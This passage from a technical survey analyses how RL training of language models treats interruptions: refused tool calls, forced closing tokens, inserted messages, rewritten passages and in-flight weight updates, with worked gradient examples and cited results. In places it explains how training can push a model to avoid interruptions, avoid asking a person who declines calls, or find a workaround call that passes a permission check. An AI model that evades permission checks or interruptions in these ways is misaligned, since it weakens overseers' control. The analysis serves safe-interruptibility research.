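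The opposite error is to count a server fault as the model's failure, which trains the model to avoid whatever it was doing at the time. Pu and colleagues call this the conservative direction. It is safer in that it doesn't reward the model for causing crashes, but it can still make the model less likely to use a good tool.

Song and colleagues do not penalise the model for some mistakes that are probably its own. When a model writes a malformed tool call, one of their harnesses asks for a new response, and training drops the abandoned attempt. They also discard runs with too many branches, which usually come from repeated or failed generation. This keeps corrupted data out of the update. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* instead describes subtracting a penalty for calls with missing or incorrect parameters, whatever the outcome of the run.

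### Calls refused by a permission check

A tool call blocked by a permission check is harder to classify. Suppose a model writes a call to change a file, and the check blocks it, so the file stays the same. This could be a failed tool call or an interruption, depending on what counts as an action and what the training program records.

In the token-level MDP, a refused tool call is a state transition if the call stays in the text and a refusal message follows. Every token the model chose has been written, and the refusal is the environment's response.

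If the action is a whole call, the refusal can be an action modification. The model chose "change the file", the check replaced it with "do nothing", and the environment responded to "do nothing". This description holds only if the check acts before the environment responds and the program records "do nothing" as the executed action.

Suppose the check refuses half of all calls at random. The task succeeds 90% of the time if the check allows the call and 20% of the time if it refuses. A slower method that needs no permission succeeds 60% of the time.

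- **As a transition**, the call is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Q-learning comes to prefer the slower method, as every other learner does.
- **As an action modification**, Q-learning updates its estimate for the call only when the call goes through. The estimate settles at 0.9, and the learner keeps making the call as if nobody would refuse it.

If the check refuses a call every time and the refusals are treated as action modifications, Q-learning never updates its estimate for the call from the starting value, as at a fixed length limit. The learner may then go on proposing the forbidden call indefinitely. If the refusals are treated as transitions instead, Q-learning learns that the call achieves nothing.

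As with the rule for recoding events, the designer has to decide whether the model should plan around the refusal. A permanent restriction, such as a ban on changing payroll records, will still apply when people use the model, so the model should learn from it. A person who declines a call during training is more like the operator in the 2016 theorems, and the designer may not want the model to learn to avoid asking that person.

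GRPO doesn't offer this choice because it uses the final outcome, so the call is worth 0.55 even if the harness records the refusal as a replaced action. Song and colleagues' system trains on exactly the tokens the model generated, however the harness rewrites a call before running it.

Software errors can modify a model's actions. Song and colleagues found that some harnesses read a tool call while the model is still writing it and occasionally cut off a correct one. The harness then executes a different call from the one the model chose, but the update penalizes the tokens of the correct call for any failure that results. They fixed this by reading the call only after the model had finished its turn.

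A model trained on the outcome can avoid refusals by giving up the forbidden change, asking for permission, or finding a different call that has the same effect and passes the check. If the verifier examines only the final result, a workaround that completes the task earns the full reward. The extra advantage in *The Cost of Failure* also covers rejected actions, so it would increase the pressure to avoid refusals. Because that advantage depends on whether calls execute, it would treat a successful workaround like any other call that executes.

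## Tokens forced or text inserted during generation

Some programs change the text while the model is writing it. The most common case involves reasoning models, which write their reasoning, then a special token that closes it, and then the answer. If the reasoning runs too long, a program can insert the closing token. The model can then still answer, whereas a plain length limit would end the text before the answer.

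Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, trained models this way with GRPO. Each answer had a limit of about 1,000 tokens for the reasoning and another 1,000 for the solution. If the model had not closed its reasoning by the limit, the program added the closing marker, and the model wrote its solution from the unfinished reasoning.

### Four kinds of edit

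A program can force a token and then either train the model as if it had chosen that token or use a loss mask to leave the token out of the update. It can also insert a message from outside, such as a user's correction, or rewrite a passage the model has already written. The answers to the three questions depend on the edit.

| Edit | Where does the change enter? | Does training observe the uninterrupted course? | Which tokens does the update credit? |
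|---|---|---|---|
| Forced token, credited | It replaces the chosen token (action modification) | Only if the program sometimes leaves the model alone | All of them, including the forced one |
| Forced token, masked | It replaces the chosen token (action modification) | Only if the program sometimes leaves the model alone | Only the model's own |
| Inserted message | It follows the model's last token (state transition) | Only if some answers receive no message | Normally only the model's own |
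| Rewritten passage | It changes the text so far, which is the state | Only if the program also keeps and finishes the original | Those of the old passage, the new one or both |

A forced token is the closest match to an interruption in the 2016 sense. In the budget example, the initiation function depends only on the text so far and returns 1 when the reasoning reaches its limit. The interruption policy always chooses the closing marker, a token that the model could have chosen itself. The environment still appends the executed token to the text, and the verifier applies the same check. The interruption is temporary, because the model chooses every token of the solution that follows.

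As at a fixed length limit, though, θ is 1, so training never shows what longer reasoning would have achieved.

A designer could also describe an inserted message of 20 tokens as 20 forced tokens. The text would be the same, but in Q-learning the message's effects change the value of the token before it only if the message is treated as a state transition, meaning the environment's response. A user's correction contains information that the model should use, so it makes more sense to treat it as a state transition.

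### The gradient when forced tokens are masked

Let $m_t$ be 1 if the model chose token t and 0 if the program forced it. Let $g_t$ be the probability that the program forces a token after the text so far, and let φ be the rule by which it picks one. The probability of an answer, together with the record of who chose each token, is

$$\prod_{t:\,m_t=1} (1-g_t)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\prod_{t:\,m_t=0} g_t\,\varphi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

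Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, so the gradient of the logarithm contains only the tokens that the model chose. Multiplying by the reward minus a baseline and averaging gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here J is the average reward with the forced tokens in place, and the right side is the ordinary policy-gradient update with those tokens masked. If the trigger depends only on the text so far, the masked update is the exact gradient of J. GRPO's length averaging and limits on probability ratios alter the update, as they do without interruptions. As in the two-state example, the mask doesn't change the credit for earlier choices, so training still pushes the model to avoid the edit.

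In the earlier example, the model can guess and be right 60% of the time, or work through the problem and be right 90% of the time. Suppose a program forces the closing marker in half of the long answers, chosen at random, and answers from the unfinished reasoning are right 40% of the time. Working through the problem then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Training still favours it over guessing, but by 0.05 instead of 0.3. If answers from unfinished reasoning were right less than 30% of the time, the model would learn to guess.

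If the program treats the forced marker as the model's own output, the update gains an extra term, $(r-b)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{marker})$. In the example, the mean reward is 0.625 if both routes are equally likely. Answers with a forced marker average 0.4, so the marker has an average advantage of −0.225 before any division by the standard deviation. The update therefore makes the model less likely to close its reasoning at the point where the program forces it to close. Because the network uses the same weights for all texts, the update could also make the model slower to close its reasoning elsewhere.

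The extra term can be large. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit, the raw score the network gives it, is 1 minus the token's probability. This is 0.999 for a forced marker with a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a typical token with a probability of 0.9.

Xu and colleagues' formula uses the probability of the answer under the budget. Read literally, it gives the forced marker a probability of 1 whatever the weights are, so the marker contributes no gradient.

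Ma and colleagues derived a similar mask for control tasks in March 2026. Their version also covers a program that intervenes with some probability g but doesn't record when it did. Each executed action then gets the weight

$$\frac{(1-g)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{g\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1-g)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

which is the probability that the model's own policy chose it. If g is 0.5 and the model closes its reasoning with probability 0.1, a closing marker in the text gets a weight of 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Any other token gets a weight of 1.

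Ma and colleagues see the mask as a drawback because the policy learns nothing from the steps where it most needs help. Their own method for continuous control adds a correction to the action the policy proposes. The executed action therefore depends on the trained weights, so the derivation would not cover this method.

### What happens when the budget is lifted

Xu and colleagues' results fit the prediction that earlier tokens adapt to the forced marker. Their 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from about 7% to 20% on AIME 2024 under the training budget. Without the budget, it used on average over 30% fewer tokens than the original model across the mathematics tests. A 14-billion-parameter programming model shortened its answers on LiveCodeBench by 37%, from 17,815 tokens to 11,145. Xu and colleagues call the shortening surprising, but a policy gradient can be expected to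 produce it.

Without a budget, the mathematics model's score on AIME 2024 fell modestly, from 41% to 35%, and the programming model's score on LiveCodeBench rose slightly, from 58.1% to 58.4%. Xu and colleagues did not train a comparable model without forced markers, so their results can't show how much of the change the markers caused.

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Budget Internalization*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an 8K-token limit and varied only how training treated unfinished answers. When these answers received a reward of 0, the trained model beat the original on AIME by 41 percentage points with 8K tokens each, but trailed it by 22 points with 64K each.

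This loss is much larger than those in the earlier length-limit experiments, probably because the limit was so tight for this model. Before training, 95% of its AIME answers ran past 8K tokens. Learned brevity can therefore be a serious distortion if users later allow longer answers.

In another version, the training program closed the unfinished reasoning and gave the model up to 120 extra tokens to answer. This removed most of the loss at 64K but also most of the gain at 8K. The toy example suggests that this happened because the limit penalizes long reasoning less once unfinished reasoning can earn a reward. Xu and colleagues' models did become much briefer with forced markers, but their reasoning budget was one-eighth as large, so forced answers probably earned less reward. The models and data also differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

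A model may learn to be brief by imitating shortened reasoning, as well as by avoiding the loss of reward when its own answers are cut off. Zavidnyi and colleagues produced a similar effect without reinforcement learning by fine-tuning a model on artificially shortened reasoning. Fine-tuning on naturally short reasoning did not have this effect.

### Letting the original reasoning continue

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model on forced endings while still observing its uninterrupted reasoning. Their program lets the model reason for up to 8,000 tokens. It then copies the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, ends the reasoning in each copy and has the model write four short answers from it. The extra answers added less than 10% to the training time.

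Each budget $b_j$ has a weight $P_j$. A reasoning token at position t is credited only with the results from budgets that include it:

$$R_t = \sum_{j:\, b_j \ge t} P_j\, r(x, z_{\le b_j})$$

where $z_{\le b_j}$ is the reasoning up to budget $b_j$ and r is the average reward of the answers written from it. Results from earlier cuts help to form the baseline. This does not bias the update, because a token cannot influence an answer written from the text before it.

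The weights on the cut and full-length versions of an answer determine whether the model adapts to the cuts. In the toy example, suppose a long answer has one cut version with a 40% chance of being right and one full-length version with a 90% chance. With equal weights, the long route is worth 0.65, as before. With all the weight on the full-length version, the long route is worth 0.9, although the model is still trained to answer from unfinished reasoning.

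Qi and colleagues tested this second setting, and the resulting model beat one trained with GRPO at every reasoning budget. Training can therefore teach a model to cope with forced endings without penalizing its reasoning for them. Forced endings can still affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers, and because 8,000 tokens is still a hard limit. The method also requires copying a text and continuing both versions, which is much harder once the model has acted on real files or websites.

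*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) takes a different approach to the same cuts, deliberately making them part of the task through its rewards. A stretch of reasoning earns a positive reward if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a negative reward if it does the reverse.

### When the trigger depends on the proposed token

A program can also replace a certain token when the model proposes it. For example, when the model proposes the token that ends its reasoning, the program can write "Wait" instead, so that the model continues.

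Suppose the model proposes to close its reasoning with probability p at some point, and the program overrides every such proposal. The override disrupts the reasoning, and the final answer is right 70% of the time. If the model instead chooses to continue, the answer is right 80% of the time. The average reward is $J = 0.7p + 0.8(1-p)$, so the exact gradient is $-0.1\,\nabla p$. Without overrides, closing would give a right answer 90% of the time, and the gradient would be $+0.1\,\nabla p$.

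Now let the program mask the overridden proposals. Only the answers in which the model continued by itself contribute at this point:

$$(0.8 - b)\,\nabla(1-p) = (b - 0.8)\,\nabla p$$

If p is 0.2 and the baseline is the mean reward, b is 0.78 and the masked gradient is $-0.02\,\nabla p$. The mask removes the direct penalty for proposing to close, which was $(0.7 - 0.78)\,\nabla p = -0.08\,\nabla p$. The remaining $-0.02\,\nabla p$ comes from the answers that continued. They earned more than the mean reward, so the update makes continuing more likely and closing less likely.

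In general, with the mean as the baseline, the mask multiplies the gradient at this point by p. With a baseline of 0, the masked gradient would instead be $-0.8\,\nabla p$, and the model would learn not to close its reasoning even if overrides improved its answers.

Masking also leaves the credit for earlier tokens unchanged, so the model can still learn to write reasoning that makes it less likely to propose the forbidden token. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the mask weakens the incentive to change the current choice but not the incentive to steer towards other states.

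*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes training with this kind of trigger. The program replaces the model's closing marker with a new token, and GRPO improves the interruption by adjusting only that token's embedding. All other weights stay fixed, so the model cannot learn to avoid the override.

Another option is to reject a forbidden token and sample again. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, studied this for safety filters. If Z(s) is the total probability of the allowed actions, the executed action has probability π(a|s)/Z(s), and the correct gradient has two terms:

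$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{Z_\theta(s)} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(s)$$

Programs commonly use only the first term, as if the model had chosen freely among all actions. Yang and colleagues point out that this can lead to a worse policy even if the filter is always right.

A token forced by masking is a special case. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) forces the closing marker during testing by setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. This allows only one token, so Z equals that token's probability, the two terms cancel, and the gradient is zero.

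Using the correct gradient does not make the model safely interruptible. Yang and colleagues say that their method will probably not learn the same base policy as training without a filter. It learns the base policy that works best with the filter in place.

### Inserted messages and rewritten passages

For inserted text, *What Broke & Why* recommends building the loss mask piece by piece as the answer grows, and having the program check it before every update. Without a mask, training teaches the model to predict a search engine's output as if the model had generated it. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that omitting the mask also destabilises training, with sudden jumps in gradient size when the environment returns unexpected text.

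Some inserted text is meant to change how the model behaves. In *BudgetThinker* (2025), a program inserts special tokens that show how much of the model's budget remains, from seven eighths down to one eighth. GRPO then trains the model with a reward that also depends on length. The model should plan around these tokens, so it is right to treat them as state transitions.

Rewriting a passage breaks a basic rule of the token-level MDP, that the next state is the old text plus one token. It also complicates the update, because the training program has to compute each token's probability from the text that was in context when the model generated it, and that text may no longer be in the record.

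In *InftyThink+* (2026), the model reasons for a while, writes a summary and continues from the summary. In one test, a program interrupted the model after either 5,000 tokens or a random number between 3,000 and 6,000, instead of letting it choose when to pause. Before reinforcement learning, this lowered scores by about 1 point on AIME 2024 and nearly 2 on AIME 2025. The gap grew after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model had learned when to pause and that badly timed interruptions then lowered its scores more.

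Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, edit answers after the model has finished them. Their program finds where the reasoning first contains the correct answer, removes the reasoning after a safe stopping point, adds a closing statement and has the model write the final answer again. An edited answer that passes the check scores 1, a correct original scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1.

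In a group of two correct originals and their two edited versions, the originals have an advantage of −1 and the edits +1. Without a mask, the update would discourage the good reasoning at the start of each original. Wei and colleagues therefore mask the part that the two versions share, but only in the original. Crediting a model with text it did not choose is sometimes a bug, but they do it deliberately with the edited ending because they want the model to learn to stop there. They say the result is not an unbiased on-policy GRPO estimate.

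### RAIL: changing how answers are sampled

*Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention" in a broader sense. Its method, RAIL, picks a point in an agent's run, starts 4, 8 or 12 new continuations from there and sets how randomly the model samples them, without forcing any tokens.

GRPO needs rewards that differ within a group, so RAIL looks for points where new continuations will make the rewards differ more. At first, simple rules choose where to branch while a small network learns to predict the gain in reward variance. The network then replaces the rules, intervenes only when the predicted gain is large enough, and keeps learning as the language model changes.

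Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four agent benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GRPO, 32 runs per task | Best competing method | RAIL | Average runs per task with RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system tasks | 27.5 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 10.9 |
| Database tasks | 57.7 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 12.0 |
| Web shopping | 41.7 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 11.2 |
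| Questions about tables | 84.3 | 84.5 | 86.8 | 13.4 |

RAIL's update does not correct for the change in sampling. Its most exploratory setting for the first two benchmarks uses a temperature of 1.6, which flattens the token probabilities. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the second appears about 20% of the time at 1.6. A correct estimate for the original policy would therefore require weighting that token by about one half. RAIL instead keeps the ordinary GRPO ratio, which is 1 in these experiments because each batch gets a single update.

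Zhang and colleagues say that the update is not "an unbiased estimator of the original-policy expectation under arbitrary interventions". They chose not to correct the bias because the correction weights multiply over a long text and become very noisy. Some sampling settings also exclude unlikely tokens altogether, and no weight can make up for a token that never appears. The results show that a biased update can still train a better agent, but the experiments measure only task success, so they do not show whether the model learns to seek or avoid the points where RAIL intervenes.

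### Interrupting a model after training

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tested how already-trained models cope with interruptions. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 on mathematics and programming problems. Each model first wrote its complete reasoning. The researchers then cut the reasoning between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

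| Interruption | Effect on accuracy | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop: the program closes the reasoning | Usually lower the earlier the stop | Leakage: the model goes on reasoning inside its answer |
| Request to answer faster | Little change on easy problems; drops of up to 30% on hard ones | Panic: the model abandons its reasoning almost at once and answers wrongly |
| Update that changes the problem | Drops of up to 60%, mostly for late updates | Self-doubt: the model questions the update and carries on with the old problem |

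After an early hard stop, some answers were up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, models often continued their reasoning in code comments. A forced closing marker therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning ends. A budget that counts only reasoning tokens can understate how many tokens the model generates.

Self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors after updates, although GPT-OSS showed little of it. Wu and colleagues added a sentence in the model's voice saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier mathematics benchmarks but only reduced it on AIME and in programming.

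Developers can train models to handle such insertions. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the model at first wrote longer answers to compensate when its reasoning was cut short, and sometimes repeated the closing marker after the program had inserted it. Both problems disappeared after supervised training on examples with truncated reasoning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a later family of models that also lets users set a reasoning budget.

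None of these tests can detect learned avoidance. Wu and colleagues did not train the models, so the interruptions could not change what a model later did. The model also wrote the text before the cut without being interrupted, so this text can't show an attempt to prevent an interruption.

Avoidance could even improve a model's score on such a test. If training under forced stops had taught a model to guess, it would have little reasoning to cut. An interruption would then hardly change its accuracy, so it would look robust even though it had given up the better method. To detect this, a developer would have to train one copy of the model with interruptions and one without, then compare how both behave without interruptions.

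## Pauses in generation to load new weights

When training engineers write about interrupted generation, they usually mean a pause between two tokens while the program loads newer weights. The model then continues the same answer with the new weights.

Training systems pause generation to load new weights because answers vary widely in length. In the simplest systems, the model writes a whole batch of answers before the trainer updates the weights, so everything waits for the longest answer. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a training step in which the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average answer had 3,536. Hardware that wrote an average answer was therefore idle for 88.5% of the generation phase.

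Newer systems train on finished answers while others are still incomplete. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) use the term "in-flight weight update" for loading new weights partway through an answer. Engineers also speak of partial rollouts, where a rollout is one generated answer or agent run. In the PipelineRL experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same reward on mathematics about twice as fast as with conventional training.

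### How DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash pauses an answer

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a system in which generation and training take turns on the same processors.

1. The program keeps a set number of answers in progress. When enough answers have finished to match the size of a GRPO group, it starts on a new question, even if the finished answers belong to different questions.
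2. While the model writes, the program saves two records for every token. One is the key-value cache, the intermediate results that the network reuses when it computes later tokens. The other is the expert routing, which shows which of the network's many specialised parts processed the token.
3. Once enough finished answers have accumulated, the program stops all unfinished ones at a token boundary.
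4. The trainer updates the weights. If an answer spans several versions of the model, the trainer joins the routing records from each part instead of recomputing them with the new weights.
5. The program loads the new weights, and the model continues each unfinished answer from the saved cache. The program deletes an answer's records when the answer is complete.

Other systems differ mainly in what they do with the cache. *Motif 3* (2026), on a model from Motif Technologies, describes a brief pause, after which generation also continues from the old cache with the new weights. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) discards the cache and recomputes it with the new weights. This takes time, but interrupting answers still generated 12–17% more tokens per second than waiting for the longest answer to finish.

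Hu and colleagues avoid mixed answers by running several versions of the weights at once, so that every answer finishes under the version that began it. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which each generating process completes its current small batch before loading new weights.

| System | Weights that finish the answer | Cache after an update | Treatment of old data |
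|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | the newest | kept | masks tokens that are too old |
| *Motif 3* | the newest | kept | drops answers more than one update old |
| Fu and colleagues | the newest | recomputed | limits how old the answers in a batch can be |
| Hu and colleagues | those that began it | kept | limits how many versions run at once |

### Correcting for tokens from older weights

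A policy gradient assumes that the current policy sampled the tokens it learns from. When older weights wrote some of them, the trainer can correct for this by importance sampling. The program stores the probability that each token had when the model sampled it, and the trainer compares it with the token's probability under the current weights. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, write the ratio for token t in a form equivalent to

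$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_t(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where μ_t is the version that sampled the token, which can change partway through an answer. Before any limits on the ratio, an answer with advantage A contributes

$$\sum_t \rho_t\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with a pause between them, and the trainer now holds the weights that wrote the second one.

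| Token | Stored probability | Current probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, from the old weights | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| second, from the new weights | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

In 100 attempts, the old weights produce the first token about 50 times, and the current weights would produce it about 60 times. Counting each occurrence 1.2 times corrects for the difference.

The correction is only approximate, because the reward depends on the whole answer. The model sampled this answer with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and its current probability is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so an exact correction would give both tokens a weight of 0.48 / 0.4 = 1.2. Engineers avoid multiplying the ratios of all the tokens because the product becomes unmanageable in long answers. For example, 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each would give a weight of about 21,000.

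Even single-token ratios can be extreme. Motif Technologies limits them to between 0.2 and 5, Piché and colleagues cap them at 5, and one of Bai and colleagues' methods drops every token whose ratio falls outside a set range.

The stored probability also accounts for an old cache, since the model used that probability to draw the token. Recomputing it later from the text would leave out the cache's effect. *TeleChat to Xing4* (China Telecom, 2026) likewise describes keeping the original probabilities rather than recomputing them under newer weights.

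Fu and colleagues found a further problem with PPO's limit on the ratio. Suppose a token had probability 0.5 when the model generated it and 0.7 just before the update. Its ratio is already 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the update would not reinforce it even if the answer was correct. They instead apply the limit to the ratio between the token's probability during the update and its probability just before. That ratio starts at 0.7/0.7 = 1, so the update can still reinforce the token. They also multiply the token's contribution by 1.4 to correct for its having been sampled at probability 0.5 rather than 0.7.

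They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model by varying the maximum age of the training data, measured in updates. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024.

| Maximum age in updates | Ordinary PPO | Limit measured from recent weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | not applicable |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| no limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Each score comes from a single run, and ordinary PPO did worse with an age limit of 4 than with a limit of 8, so the individual figures are unreliable. But the corrected method scored higher in every row, though it still lost about five points when there was no limit on the data's age.

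### The three questions

The change happens between two token choices. The program still executes every token the model chose, and the verifier applies the same check, so only the policy changes, as in the 2016 definition. In that definition, however, a separate policy takes over from the learner temporarily, whereas here the learner's own latest weights replace the old ones permanently. Relative to the learner's latest policy, the beginning of the answer is the part that came from a different policy.

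Short answers often finish without a pause, but long ones seldom do. When a long answer is paused, training never includes the ending the old weights would have written. That ending isn't needed, because safe interruptibility concerns how well the current policy would do if left alone, and a continuation by newer weights is normally a better guide to that.

The update credits each token that the model wrote, using that token's own ratio, unless a mask removes the token for being too old. The masked tokens are usually at the start of long answers, where the model may have chosen its approach to the problem. In the toy example, if the mask removes the first token of every long answer, only the short answers still influence the choice between a guess and a worked solution. With both routes equally likely and the mean reward as the baseline, the update towards "long" falls from 0.075 to 0.0375,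 so the model still learns the right preference, but more slowly.

### Whether there is anything to avoid

Nothing in the text shows where a pause occurred, but a model can learn to avoid interruptions without detecting them if they lower its reward. A pause by itself does not lower the reward. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes an explicit rule that an interruption "neither assigns a terminal reward" nor makes the unfinished text available for training.

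A pause can still change the expected reward slightly, because different weights finish the answer. Hu and colleagues found that their model's success rate rose by about 0.11 percentage points per training step. If the toy model improved at that rate, a pause would raise the success rate of a worked solution from 90% to about 90.1%. If every worked solution were paused, guessing would become more attractive only if the pauses lowered the success rate of worked solutions below the 60% for guesses. In the two-step version of the example, the model chooses "finish" after "long" under both the old and the new weights, so Q-learning, Sarsa and a policy gradient would all value "long" at about 0.9.

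Hu and colleagues also found that fresh answers were right 58.9% of the time and answers one version old 55.6%. They attribute the gap to harder questions, which need longer answers that are more likely to be overtaken by an update. The median older answer was 47% longer than the median fresh one. When they sorted groups of 16 answers into bands by the share that were right, the gap between fresh and older answers within each band was at most 0.62 percentage points.

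The explanation is plausible, but the sorting does little to confirm it, because it sorts by the outcome being tested. If older weights made a group of answers worse, that group would move to a lower band, and comparing answers within bands would not show the harm. In the lowest band of a second comparison, fresh and older answers were both right exactly 6.25% of the time, or one answer in 16, which is probably the only score that any group in that band had. The slow improvement per step is better evidence that a pause hardly changes the reward, although the effect could be larger early in training, when a model can improve faster.

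### Treating a mixed answer as the work of one policy

Standard PPO assumes that a single old policy wrote each answer. Fu and colleagues prove that an answer written by more than one version of the model can meet this assumption. Suppose version 1 wrote the first 500 tokens and version 2 wrote the rest. A combined policy can use version 1's probabilities while the answer has fewer than 500 tokens and version 2's from then on. Because an answer only grows, the two rules never apply to the same text. Sampling from the combined policy is therefore the same process as switching weights after 500 tokens.

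The result is correct but limited:

- It holds for a given switching point. Another answer to the same question may have reached token 2,000 when the new weights arrive, and it then has a different combined policy. A GRPO group of 16 answers may involve 16 such policies.
- The proof assumes that each version's probabilities depend only on the text, which is true if the program recomputes the cache. With an old cache, they also depend on which version processed the earlier tokens. A combined policy still exists, but after the switch it is no longer exactly version 2's.
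- It does not show that the answer is good training data. The loss of five points without an age limit occurred although every mixed answer had a combined policy.
- It concerns how the model writes an answer, and says nothing about which answers reach the trainer.

Hu and colleagues object that mixed answers depart from the standard formulation of reinforcement learning and may make training worse. In their 100-step comparison, training with mixed answers ended with a lower reward than training with single-version answers under the same age limit. But in another chart in the same paper, both methods and conventional training have success rates of 57–60%, so any harm appears to be small.

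### Throwing unfinished answers away

Some systems start more answers than they need and discard the unfinished ones once enough are complete. Others restart an interrupted answer from the beginning. Both methods favour short answers, because a long answer is more likely to be interrupted. DeepSeek's earlier report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls restarting "mathematically incorrect" for this reason.

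Suppose half of a model's answers have 1,000 tokens and half have 10,000, and each 1,000 tokens has a 5% chance of being interrupted. A short answer finishes uninterrupted 95% of the time, and a long one 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Long answers therefore make up only 39% of the finished ones, whether the program discards interrupted answers or restarts them until one finishes.

DeepSeek's report adds that restarting makes the model more prone to write short answers. Whether it does depends on the baseline. If the short answers are the guesses from the toy example and the long ones the worked solutions, the updates towards "long" are as follows:

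| Baseline | No interruptions | Unfinished answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the finished answers | +0.075 | +0.071 |
| Zero | +0.075 | −0.010 |

The model still learns to prefer the worked solution if the baseline is the group's mean, as in GRPO, but it learns to guess if the baseline is zero, because guesses reach the trainer more often. No answer loses reward in this example, so the model can learn to give short answers even without the penalty that a length limit imposes.

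GRPO's baseline does not remove every bias from discarding unfinished answers. In Hu and colleagues' data, groups with one to three right answers out of 16 averaged a length of 3,755, while those with 15 or 16 averaged 2,711. Discarding unfinished answers would therefore remove more of the training data on hard questions than on easy ones. The baseline also cannot correct for any difference in quality between the long answers that are kept and those that are discarded. Masking truncated answers has the same problem.

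*DeepSeek-V4* addresses this by saving every token as soon as the model generates it. After a pause, the program continues from the saved tokens and cache. If the hardware fails, it can rebuild the cache from the tokens alone.

Continuing every answer still leaves a temporary bias toward short answers at the start of training, because these finish first. The system in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* can discard some of these early short answers and limit how many answers from each dataset are in progress. An age limit that drops whole answers can also bring the bias back, because long answers span more updates and are therefore dropped most often.
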